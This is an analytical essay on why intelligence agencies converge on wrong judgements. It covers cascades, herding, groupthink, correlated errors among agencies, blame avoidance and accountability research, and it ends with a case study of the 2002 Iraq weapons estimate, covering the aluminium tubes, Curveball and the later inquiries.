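Groupthink, as Janis describes it, comes more from loyalty and comfort than from calculation. Members of the group take each other's silence for agreement, explain away bad news and put pressure on anyone who objects. They also tend to overestimate their own side and look down on outsiders. A member of such a group may never weigh the evidence, whereas someone in a cascade has weighed it and decided that the others are probably right.

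Experimental support for Janis's theory of groupthink is mixed. Janis thought cohesion was the main danger, but in laboratory tests close-knit groups did not reliably make worse decisions than groups of strangers. A leader who announced a preference at the start made a more consistent difference, which looks more like Prendergast's mechanism than Janis's. Much of the remaining support comes from case histories of disasters, where the symptoms are easy to spot because the reader already knows the decision ended badly.

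Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, made the idea more precise with a model in which people get pleasure or distress from thinking about the future and can choose how to interpret bad news. Denial spreads when it harms other people. If my colleagues ignore the warning signs on a project that I also depend on, my prospects get worse, so the truth is more painful to face and I have more reason to ignore it too. Denial that benefits others tends not to spread. In a hierarchy, both realism and delusion pass down from the leaders.

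Groupthink seems a plausible risk in a small team that has worked on one country for years. It seems less plausible in a meeting where representatives of rival agencies argue over a text line by line, although a Senate committee blamed it for the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

### Telling them apart

The four mechanisms leave different traces, so an investigator with enough documents has some hope of distinguishing them.

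| Mechanism | Whom the analyst follows | What would weaken it | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Whoever gave a verdict earlier | Seeing the evidence behind earlier verdicts | Analysts sincerely believe the consensus, and drop it quickly after one or two clear contrary reports |
| Reputational herding | Colleagues with whom managers compare them | Verdicts that managers cannot trace to individuals | Private notes that contradict an analyst's official position |
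| Yes-men | A superior | Not knowing the superior's opinion | Judgements that change when the superior changes, although the evidence has not |
| Groupthink | A close-knit team | Outsiders who take part in the discussion | Unspoken doubts, and scorn for critics outside the team |

Private notes are probably the most useful evidence of whether analysts believed the reports they approved. If an analyst wrote in a diary that war was coming but signed off on a paper saying it was not, a cascade cannot explain the difference, because people in a cascade believe what they report. But few analysts keep such a record, and later interviews are a poor substitute.

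More than one mechanism can operate in the same case. For instance, an honest cascade might establish a mistaken line. Once managers adopt it, analysts who doubt it have a career reason to keep quiet. The first good contrary evidence would have ended the cascade, but fear of being the only one who is wrong can keep the line in place much longer. Such a case would pass the motive test only for its later years.

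### Why sixteen agencies may count as two

Agreement among many agencies sounds like strong evidence, but it may not be. Suppose each of n agencies estimates how many missiles a country has. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two agencies' errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the average estimate is

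σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the agencies were independent, m of them would give an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agencies:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 16 agencies and r = 0.5, this is 16/8.5, or about 1.9, so sixteen agencies that agree count as about two independent ones. Counting today's eighteen agencies raises the figure only from 1.88 to 1.89. It can never go above 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand agencies would count as fewer than two independent ones. One additional observer whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add more than the last fourteen agencies combined.

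An official who treats the agencies' estimates as independent when they are correlated will be much too confident. If the sixteen estimates were independent, the margin of error of their average would be a quarter of a single agency's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it is still almost three-quarters. McKee shows that a leader who will act only when confident that a threat has passed some threshold can wrongly think the case for action is solid after mistaking repeated observations for new ones. He cites the presidential commission on Iraq's weapons, which found that the "drumbeat of repetition" in the president's daily briefings suggested many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

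Analysts can make the same errors without wanting to agree. Their agencies may rely on the same defector, hire people with similar training, or start from the same earlier estimate. Unanimity can therefore be very weak evidence that a judgment is right, even if every analyst is brave and honest, and an investigator can infer almost nothing from it about their motives.

The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of agencies, and it applies to averages of numerical estimates, not to drafts that people negotiate. More importantly, nobody knows r for the American agencies. Estimating it would require a long record of each agency's separate forecasts and what happened afterwards. The 0.5 is only an illustration, though it is probably too low for subjects on which all the agencies depend on one source.

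### Garicano and Posner on September 11 and Iraq

The economist Luis Garicano and Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied this sort of reasoning to intelligence in *Intelligence Failures* (2005), which analysed the organisational questions raised by the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on Iraq's weapons.

For September 11, Garicano and Posner looked at what agents gain by cooperating. In McKee's summary of their argument, agents and agencies compete for promotions and good assignments, so they exaggerate the value of their information, delay reporting it, and keep it from rivals. Garicano and Posner also thought that the FBI combined missions that did not fit together. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, later described a choice that each field agent faces between pursuing leads that will help to solve cases already assigned to them and working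 with others to find broad patterns that might prevent an attack. Solved cases are easier to count and reward than patterns, so agents spend their time on cases. The FBI's decentralised structure suited crime-fighting very well, but for the same reason it was bad at this kind of intelligence work.

On Iraq, Garicano and Posner put more weight on herding and groupthink. They also describe a trade-off in which centralising intelligence improves information sharing but increases herding. McKee quotes them as attributing the Iraq errors to "inevitable tradeoffs necessitated by efficient organization design". They accepted, however, that other causes, such as political pressure, "may have been larger contributory factors".

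The cascade model suggests that the trade-off is less strict than it sounds, because cascades form when agencies share their conclusions without the underlying evidence. A central office would avoid some of the herding if it circulated raw reports but kept agencies from seeing one another's verdicts until they had written their own. Secrecy is the main obstacle, since raw reports can reveal who the sources are.

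McKee objected that Garicano and Posner had the direction of the failure wrong. If competition among junior staff had caused the Iraq errors, he argued, analysts would have tried to distinguish themselves, and Congress and the public would have heard rival accounts. They heard a consistent story instead, which McKee took as a sign that analysts were supplying what senior officials wanted. This inference is weak because competition produces rival accounts only if standing out is rewarded, and in Scharfstein and Stein's model people who compete for reputation copy each other. McKee himself writes that officials have less to fear from a performance review when their work resembles everyone else's. Yes-men would produce a uniform story, but so would reputational herding, a cascade, or several agencies trusting the same bad source.

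None of these papers measured how often analysts herd. Garicano and Rayo acknowledged that they used organisational failures as "parables rather than as direct evidence of causal links". The models show the conditions under which honest and capable people can end up agreeing on something false. Establishing whether those conditions held in a given agency in a given year requires looking at its files.

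## How does fear of blame change what agencies say?

Analysts may go along with a majority because being wrong alone is bad for their careers. Agencies also worry about criticism from presidents, legislators, commissions of inquiry and newspapers. Political scientists call their response blame avoidance, which means choosing what to say or do to limit later criticism, even if the result is less accurate.

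The idea of blame avoidance comes from the study of elected politicians. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that they care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave hard decisions to others and switch to popular positions. They even give up control over decisions that could have brought them credit.

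Hood (2011), in *The Blame Game*, traced blame avoidance in how public organisations present themselves, how they divide up responsibility and their standard routines. Coordination could also help agencies avoid blame, since it is hard to say whose mistake an estimate was when eighteen agencies have signed it. Hood did not think blame was all bad, because it can help establish who is responsible. An analyst who records sources carefully in case of an inquiry is both avoiding blame and doing good work.

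Career officials answer to elected politicians. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, which found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. An agency should therefore expect to hear more about one disaster than about many accurate forecasts.

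### Moving the warning threshold

Critics of intelligence agencies also alternate between complaining about opposite mistakes. After the September 11 attacks, they said the agencies had failed to connect the available evidence, and after the invasion of Iraq they said the agencies had read too much into the evidence about Iraqi weapons. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". After an agency misses a threat, critics demand more warnings, so it lowers its threshold for issuing them. The resulting false alarms damage its reputation, so it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely.

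The argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates an agency's warning threshold from its discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not. Suppose analysts summarize the evidence on each case in a single score. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless cases and 1.5 for real threats, so a score of 1 could come from either group. The agency warns whenever a score is above its threshold. The table shows two possible thresholds applied to 1,000 cases, 20 of which are real threats.

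| Threshold | Share of threats caught | Share of harmless cases that trigger a warning | Threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 40% | 2 | 393 |
| 1.25 | 60% | 11% | 8 | 104 |

The analysts are equally skilled in both rows. If an agency lowered its threshold from 1.25 to 0.25 after a disaster, it could truthfully tell Congress that it now caught 89% of threats instead of 60%. It would have six fewer misses but about 290 more false alarms. If better sources raised the average score for real threats to 2.5, the agency could keep its threshold at 1.25 and catch 89% of threats while raising false alarms on only 11% of harmless cases.

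Moving the threshold can be justified, though, because the right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In this example, 0.25 is best if a miss is about 104 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1.25 is best if it is about 23 times as bad. An agency using the lower threshold would warn once the chance of a real threat reached just under 1%, while one using the higher threshold would wait until it reached about 4%. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much, which is close to the lower threshold.

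Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, accept that an agency can usefully adjust its threshold for raising an alarm to match what its leaders want. They object that agencies instead set it in response to the latest scandal. In principle, elected leaders should decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one missed threat, but few would want to name a number for a radiological attack on an American city.

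The model also makes a blocked warning harder to interpret. Suppose an analyst has a case that scores 1, in an agency whose threshold is 1.25. Colleagues block the warning, the threat turns out to be real, and an inquiry concludes that the analyst was right and the bureaucracy did not listen. But if the agency had issued a warning for every case that looked at least as bad, it would have caught about two more threats per 1,000 cases and raised about 50 more false alarms. That might well be worth it, but the colleagues could have blocked the warning by applying a reasonable standard consistently, not out of fear.

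Tetlock and Mellers say their curves are hypothetical. Nobody outside the agencies, and possibly nobody inside them, knows how well American analysts could tell threats from non-threats in 2001 or 2003. The September 11 attacks and the Iraq error fit their account, since a miss was followed by a false alarm. But the two cases involved different sources and questions, and a single swing is weak evidence of a cycle. A proper test would need the rates of hits and false alarms before and after each scandal.

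Critics can also change their minds about procedures. After 2001 they wanted the agencies to share more and criticised the CIA for staying out of SIPRNet, a network that many agencies used to share secret documents. In 2010 an army private at a remote post in Iraq copied thousands of documents from the network and passed them to WikiLeaks. Tetlock and Mellers observe that the CIA's decision looked wise after the leak.

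### Forecasts that cannot be wrong

An agency can also protect itself by making its errors hard to identify. Tetlock and Mellers think this is a rational response to critics who will blame it for events that nobody could have predicted. The agency will write estimates that are as informative as it can honestly make them, but also as hedged and untestable as it can get away with.

They invented a forecast that North Korea will "quite likely" go on making threats to extort aid, but that a change of leadership raises the possibility of a sharp turn towards either confrontation or conciliation. The new leaders will probably try to establish themselves early, it adds, when the risk of a coup is greatest. A reader could call this forecast far-sighted whether the regime did nothing new, attacked Seoul, opened up its economy or fell.

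Kent had already argued for numerical odds, and Tetlock and Mellers find the usual reasons for refusing them weak. An analyst who means anything from 10% to 70%, they write, should say so. They take more seriously the objection that events like the collapse of the Soviet Union happen only once, so no single forecast can be shown to be wrong unless it gave odds of 0 or 100%. They propose scoring large numbers of forecasts together, because an analyst whose "80%" events happen half the time is overconfident even if each event was unique.

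Fear of blame is a plausible explanation for vague wording, but vagueness also helps agencies that disagree to sign the same text, and some analysts probably use vague words because their predecessors did. An investigator cannot tell from the wording alone which of these happened. Stronger evidence of fear of blame would be an estimate that became vaguer in later drafts although nobody had objected to the judgement itself.

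### Preventing terrorism or preventing blame

The events people blame governments for may not be the most likely ones. *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) tested this with imaginary terrorist attacks on the United States. The researchers first asked 60 students how the Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Just over half wanted it to balance the likelihood of an attack against its consequences, and only 1% wanted it to concentrate on the attacks that would bring it the most blame.

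People's judgements of particular attacks were rather different. The researchers asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to stop attacks on landmarks such as the Golden Gate Bridge. At the end of the same hour-long session, in what appeared to be a separate survey, the students rated how likely terrorists were to attempt each attack. They said they would blame the government more for a hijacked airliner than for a truck bomb (3.5 to 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they thought the truck bomb more likely (4.7 to 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 10).

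The next group, members of the Decision Analysis Society, should have done better because they weigh probabilities and consequences for a living. Nearly 300 of them completed the survey. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, and the others rated how likely each attack was. All of them then rated how much budget priority each attack deserved. On average, an analyst's priorities correlated 0.63 with blame and only 0.23 with likelihood. Among those with doctorates and at least ten years' experience, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.20.

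A third study, of 115 adults, suggests that the experts may have been budgeting according to the severity of attacks rather than to avoid blame. When the researchers controlled for how severe people thought each attack would be, the relationship between blame and budgets was no longer statistically significant. People may want to prevent the most terrible attacks and also blame the government more when it fails to stop them. Considering severity is sensible, but likelihood should get more weight than it did.

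In the last study, 180 adults judged 12 attacks, and some of them saw a ranking of how likely each one was. The researchers attributed the ranking to experts, although it came from 20 members of the public. People who saw it gave the likelier attacks higher budget priority, and the correlation between likelihood and priority rose from about zero to 0.67. Their judgements of blame did not change. An official who spends money on the likeliest threats may therefore win support beforehand but get little sympathy afterwards for explaining that the attack that happened was very improbable. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because each group had only about 18 people and the difference between budgets and blame fell just short of statistical significance.

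McGraw and colleagues did not survey policymakers or examine their decisions, so their results are better evidence of the pressure the public puts on officials than of how officials respond to it.

### Does having to answer for a judgement improve it?

Blame can distort judgement, but experiments do not show that analysts would do better if they answered to nobody. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that the effect of accountability depends on what people must answer for, to whom, and when they find out. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose views they do not know. They tend to move towards the audience's views if they know them, and to look for reasons why they were right if they have already committed themselves.

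Later work by Tetlock and Mellers cites similarly mixed results. In some studies, accountability improved people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made people defensive, led them to put more into failing projects, or made them pay attention to irrelevant details. An intelligence analyst's situation poorly matches the best conditions in the review, because the analyst already knows the agency's view from its analytic line, and inquiries come long after the judgement is published.

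Many psychologists have recommended judging people on how they reason (process accountability) instead of on whether they are right (outcome accountability). They worry that people judged only on results will cling to bad decisions, think less carefully or conform. American agencies already lean towards judging reasoning, since the people who grade their papers against Directive 203 normally don't assess accuracy.

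Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, pointed out that most of the experiments behind this advice lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers. Their own experiment ran for ten months from August 2014, as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. The 1,850 volunteers could each answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could change their forecasts as often as they liked.

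After the volunteers had 90 minutes of training in forecasting, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. They told one group that only accuracy counted and another that only the quality of its reasoning counted. The second group received a monthly reasoning score, based half on other forecasters' ratings of its explanations and half on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and reading the news. The researchers told the third group that accuracy and reasoning counted equally.

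The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores 0.125 if it happens. The table shows the score of each group's averaged forecasts and how often other forecasters changed their forecasts after reading an explanation by someone in the group.

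| What the group answered for | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The group held accountable for accuracy did best, and its lead over the group held accountable for reasoning grew during the season. The difference is modest. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 63% chance would score 0.28, and one who always gave it 59% would score about 0.33. Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and a gap appeared only on later ones.

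In all three groups, forecasters who reported following the advice about good reasoning more often were more accurate. But people rewarded for following it were less accurate than people rewarded for being right. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged only on accuracy are freer to experiment and to drop methods that don't work.

People judged on the quality of their reasoning wrote more convincing explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, but the reasoning group's explanations did not improve accuracy more than the others did. This is a little worrying for an agency that depends on coordination, because an analyst can become better at persuading colleagues without being right more often.

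The groups also received different feedback. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy got a score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those held accountable for reasoning learned the outcomes but got their detailed accuracy scores only after the season ended. Better feedback may therefore explain part of the difference between the groups. A separate comparison found a larger gap between people accountable for accuracy (0.28) and people accountable for nothing (0.41), but it is harder to interpret because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and gave the unaccountable group no feedback.

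### Bad news that nobody writes down

In the cases so far, analysts at least wrote something down. Officials may also prefer not to receive a written warning, because a document could later show that they knew. People call this plausible deniability.

Garicano and Rayo explain the effect of fear of blame with a model in which the subordinate wants the same thing as the boss and is not trying to deceive anyone. The boss is running a project and can ask how it is going, but her question and the answer would become evidence that outsiders could use. If she hears bad news, goes ahead anyway and the project fails, they will punish her, whereas if she never asked, she can say she didn't know.

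Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official is considering a covert operation. Analysts would have good news for her half the time, bad news 40% of the time and hopeless news 10% of the time. The operation succeeds 90% of the time after good news, 40% after bad news and never after hopeless news. Success is worth 4 to her, calling the operation off is worth 1, and failure is worth 0.

If the official doesn't ask, she goes ahead with a 61% chance of success, worth 2.44 on average. If she asks, she goes ahead only after good news, because the punishment for failing after a warning is severe. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 1, or 2.30, so she does better by not asking. By asking, she would avoid the hopeless cases but also have to give up a gamble she likes. If success were worth only 2, she would ask, because asking would be worth 1.40 and not asking 1.22. Officials with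 the most to gain from success are the most tempted not to ask.

Garicano and Rayo quote an account in which the White House counsel told President George W. Bush in 2002, about the harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, that "for your own protection you don't need to know the details". They also cite inquiries into the oil company BP, which found that many refinery workers believed safety problems went unreported, partly for fear of blame, and that people who raised concerns sometimes got less attractive work. Their example from Iraq is weaker. A CIA analyst recalled shouting at the television when Vice President Cheney stated as fact something the analysts had found to be untrue. This suggests that Cheney disregarded the analysts' views rather than avoided asking for them.

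Two opposite remedies have been proposed. An organisation can be more open, for example by having independent monitors report to people outside the chain of command, so that officials cannot claim they didn't know. Or it can be more secretive, so that officials can hear frank advice without anyone using it against them later. Intelligence agencies are already secretive, but secrecy protects officials least after a disaster, when they most want protection, because a commission may open the files.

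Plausible deniability can block a correct assessment without any consensus, since it needs only one official who would rather not know and one subordinate who understands this. It can also leave no trace in the files, as can happen when colleagues settle a doubt before anyone writes a draft.

### From volunteers to career officials

The tournament is the best evidence here on how accountability affects forecasts, but its conditions made learning unusually easy. It gave people more than a hundred questions with clear answers and let them see the results within months. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback, as is usual in intelligence work. The volunteers also had little to lose, and they could quit more easily than a CIA analyst could resign. Between 14% and 22% of each group dropped out.

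Being held accountable for accuracy in the tournament was also very different from being blamed for a disaster. The researchers scored every forecast, so someone who correctly gave a low probability to fifty wars that did not happen got credit for each one, while a commission of inquiry looks at the war that did happen. The tournament results therefore support scoring forecasts continuously, which agencies could do long before anything goes wrong, but they do not show that public blame makes agencies more accurate.

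Agencies might have trouble doing this honestly. Tetlock and Mellers recall that when H. J. Heinz paid bonuses to division managers only if earnings rose, the managers changed the timing of shipments to make sure they did. Managers of analysts could similarly add easy questions to their list or reclassify a mistake as "almost right". Analysts might not want the scheme either, since economic theory predicts that people whose results depend heavily on luck will prefer a fixed salary for following the rules.

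Blame probably falls unevenly within an agency. Readers seldom learn who wrote a paper, so public criticism falls first on the agency's leaders, who also have more influence over the final wording and may fear punishment by political leaders. A junior analyst may worry more about a manager's next performance review. If so, experiments that hold people accountable for their own forecasts could miss much of what happens when senior people edit someone else's forecast.

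Tetlock and Mellers point out that the agencies have a very large collection of managers' ratings of how well analysts reason, and could compare these ratings with how often the same analysts turned out to be right. They note that managers may give better ratings to analysts who share their opinions. If analysts who disagreed with their managers got worse ratings than equally accurate colleagues who agreed, that would be direct evidence that the agencies reward agreement.

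## Was the Iraq weapons estimate a failure of consensus?

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons is the strongest test of the consensus explanation, because investigators later read files that outsiders normally don't see. Staff of the Senate's intelligence committee interviewed more than 200 people, and a presidential commission had access to every document behind the agencies' judgements. Both inquiries found that colleagues had dismissed good objections about a shipment of aluminium tubes and an Iraqi informant. But they found hardly anyone in the agencies who had thought that Iraq had no weapons.

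### A false alarm in three weeks

In the CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They put its chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, "much of it added in the last year". They also judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have one but was likely to by 2007 to 2009.

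After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological stocks by 1992, and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. The *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the presidential WMD Commission's 2005 report, credits the agencies with little except their judgement that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed.

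The agencies wrote the estimate in a hurry. Senator Richard Durbin asked for it on 9 September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate a war, and they printed it on 1 October. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the officers who manage estimates would ideally have about three months. The committee's chapter on *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* notes that the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons. They circulated a draft on 23 September, held a single all-day meeting on it two days later and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council told Senate staff that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

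Haste probably did not cause the main errors. The people who drafted the estimate told the commission that more time would not have changed their judgements, and the commission agreed. But a committee of nuclear specialists that might have examined the dispute over the tubes never met to discuss it.

The larger problem was that analysts had little recent evidence. In 1991, after the first Gulf War, they had learned that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than any agency had believed, and that it had hidden the programme well. When United Nations inspectors left in 1998, the agencies lost their best source of information. Analysts reasonably assumed that Iraq would use the inspectors' absence to start again, and then looked for signs that it had.

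The chemical weapons estimate shows how much analysts inferred from a few photographs. In the spring of 2002, satellites photographed tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots. Trucks of that type had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts inferred that these trucks were moving chemical weapons, that Iraq must therefore have issued such weapons to its forces, and that it must have made more within the past year. The analysts did not know that the United States had meanwhile more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, so some of the activity that looked new to them may simply not have been photographed before.

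### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge separates the kind of uranium needed for a bomb by spinning uranium gas in a very fast rotor, which has to be made of strong material. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and they obtained samples when a shipment was seized on its way there. The CIA concluded that the tubes were probably rotors. It became more confident because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

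The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, disagreed. Its specialists accepted that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes, but thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. A centrifuge Iraq had built with German help before 1991 could do four to five times as much work as one made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to make one bomb a year. It was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more than any country with a secret programme had ever run.

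The department also had a better explanation, that the tubes were meant for rockets. They had the same dimensions and alloy as those in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

Analysts who believed the tubes were for centrifuges did not properly investigate whether they were for rockets. The Army centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA refused in early September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department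 $19.27 a tube for a less precise version.

The CIA did have one good argument, that Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than a rocket seemed to need. The Iraq Survey Group later found a plausible reason, which suggests that Iraqi engineers' fear of being blamed for faulty parts helped mislead U.S. analysts. The rockets were inaccurate, and the engineers, who were also under pressure for quick results, tightened the specifications instead of finding out what was wrong.

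This case easily passes the insight test, since the Energy Department had written down the right answer more than a year before the estimate. The blockage test is less clear, because the estimate included the department's objection. In the key judgements, most agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes and related equipment "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and a sentence in parentheses noted that the Energy Department disagreed about the tubes.

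The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research printed a much fuller dissent at the end of the key judgements, where any official could have read it. The bureau accepted the Energy Department's technical case and added that Iraq was ordering very large quantities of the aluminium tubes and taking unusually little care to keep the purchases secret. It wanted better evidence before concluding that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear programme.

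The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), released to the public a few days after the classified estimate, said that most specialists thought Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges and that some thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that the "some" included the government's own centrifuge experts.

The CIA had also removed many expressions of doubt. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the missing words. For example, "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes became "Iraq has continued" them. The commission blamed an administrative muddle for some of the lost caveats. The White House had asked for a public paper in May 2002, before anyone had planned an estimate, and officials later tried to make the two texts match.

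The Energy Department's vote is the best evidence that agreement distorted the result. The department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited purchases of magnets and other equipment, the re-employment of nuclear scientists, and a report, which turned out to come from forged documents, that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. No other agency gave the Niger report much weight. The department's analyst told the commission that nobody had put political pressure on the department, but that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say the programme was dormant.

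The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said they would not have reached the nuclear judgement without the tubes. The centrifuge experts rejected the claim about the tubes and reached the same judgement from evidence that persuaded nobody else. The estimate counted both positions towards what "most agencies" believed. A senior CIA official complained that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department in this process.

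### Curveball

The agencies' main evidence that Iraq was making biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum abroad and claimed to have worked on laboratories hidden in trucks. German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans meet him. It passed its notes to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which sent out nearly 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Pentagon service did not check whether he was honest because its officials thought that was the analysts' job.

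Three other informants each gave one report that seemed to confirm the story. The Pentagon had labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but it never withdrew his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his account after the war.

There were several reasons to doubt Curveball. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used, but analysts discounted this, suggesting that the wall might be a temporary structure built to deceive them. In April 2002 a second foreign service warned that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it believed much of his story. Around the time the agencies finished the estimate, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling him. By the division chief's account, the representative called Curveball "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, and said his service would deny this in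 public. The division chief passed the warning on but did not think it mattered much, because he could not imagine that the case on biological weapons rested on Curveball.

In December 2002 an operations officer from this division argued with a CIA weapons analyst about whether Curveball was reliable. The analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst, who he thought knew the case best, much as the chairman of the warning committee had deferred to regional experts in 1973. The official's summary of the meeting played down the doubts.

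Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the problem before he presented the evidence to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The division chief says that he warned the CIA's deputy director beforehand, and that he raised the problem with the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the presentation. The deputy director does not remember such a conversation, and Tenet denies that they discussed Curveball.

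Someone had seen a serious problem, but the warning did not get through. According to the WMD Commission, the criticism became less pointed when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. The motive is harder to establish. Some people who knew about the doubts did not know how much depended on Curveball, and some who did know say they never heard the doubts. This looks more like a failure to share information than a wish for agreement. The analysts who knew about both the doubts and his importance seem to have sincerely believed him because his story matched what they expected.

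Fear of embarrassment is easier to see after the invasion. In late 2003 a CIA analyst who had investigated Curveball's past in Iraq reported that Curveball had lied. He had lost his job in 1995, and was abroad at the time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed in 1998. The analyst's office director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst later had to leave the CIA's weapons centre. A colleague who wanted to correct the chemical estimate said he had to leave too. Analysts said that managers worried about how a retreat would look to the CIA's leaders and the rest of the government. The CIA's inspector general gave more respectable reasons for the delay, including a wish to question Curveball directly first, which the agency did in March 2004. It withdrew his reports that May.

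This is good evidence that the weapons centre punished disagreement, but it concerns how slowly the CIA admitted its mistake and is only indirect evidence of why the CIA made it.

### What the inquiries found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence partly blamed groupthink. It found that analysts shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, treated ambiguous evidence as proof and explained away contrary evidence. For example, they assumed that goods with both civilian and military uses were bought for weapons, and that informants who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant. None of the agencies used a "red team", a group assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The CIA hired contractors to examine the tubes, but gave them only its own information, and they finished in a day.

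The presidential commission put more weight on poor analysis and weak management. It thought the agencies had learned an unhelpful lesson from the September 11 attacks, because this time the problem was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing". But analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said that managers rewarded judgements that fitted the accepted view and discouraged others, and the commission feared that "a culture of enforced consensus" had taken hold there.

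But the same analysts insisted that they had believed the accepted view, and the commission found nothing to contradict them. The centre does not seem to have been unusually oppressive either. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of its analysts said that some managers with strong opinions made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytic directorate. At least one of the dissenters had been pushed out before the survey, so it may slightly understate the problem there.

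In Britain, Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a similar review. It looked at the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments, which formed the backbone of a public dossier the government issued in September 2002 (Stinson 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Butler found serious flaws but no deliberate distortion. According to the Acronym Institute's summary, he found that the government had pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits" and relied too much on dissident Iraqi sources. He also thought that analysts had overreacted to their earlier underestimates, so worst-case guesses lost their caveats and became accepted wisdom. Butler declined to blame any individual and called the failure collective. PBS (2004) compared his findings to the Senate's criticism of groupthink.

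### Pressure from the White House

A rival explanation is politicisation, the shaping of intelligence judgements to suit political leaders. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts, according to its conclusion as reproduced by OnTheIssues. The commission questioned the analysts in detail, and they all denied having changed a judgement under political pressure. The CIA's ombudsman reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews, although he thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure to produce papers than any others in the agency's history.

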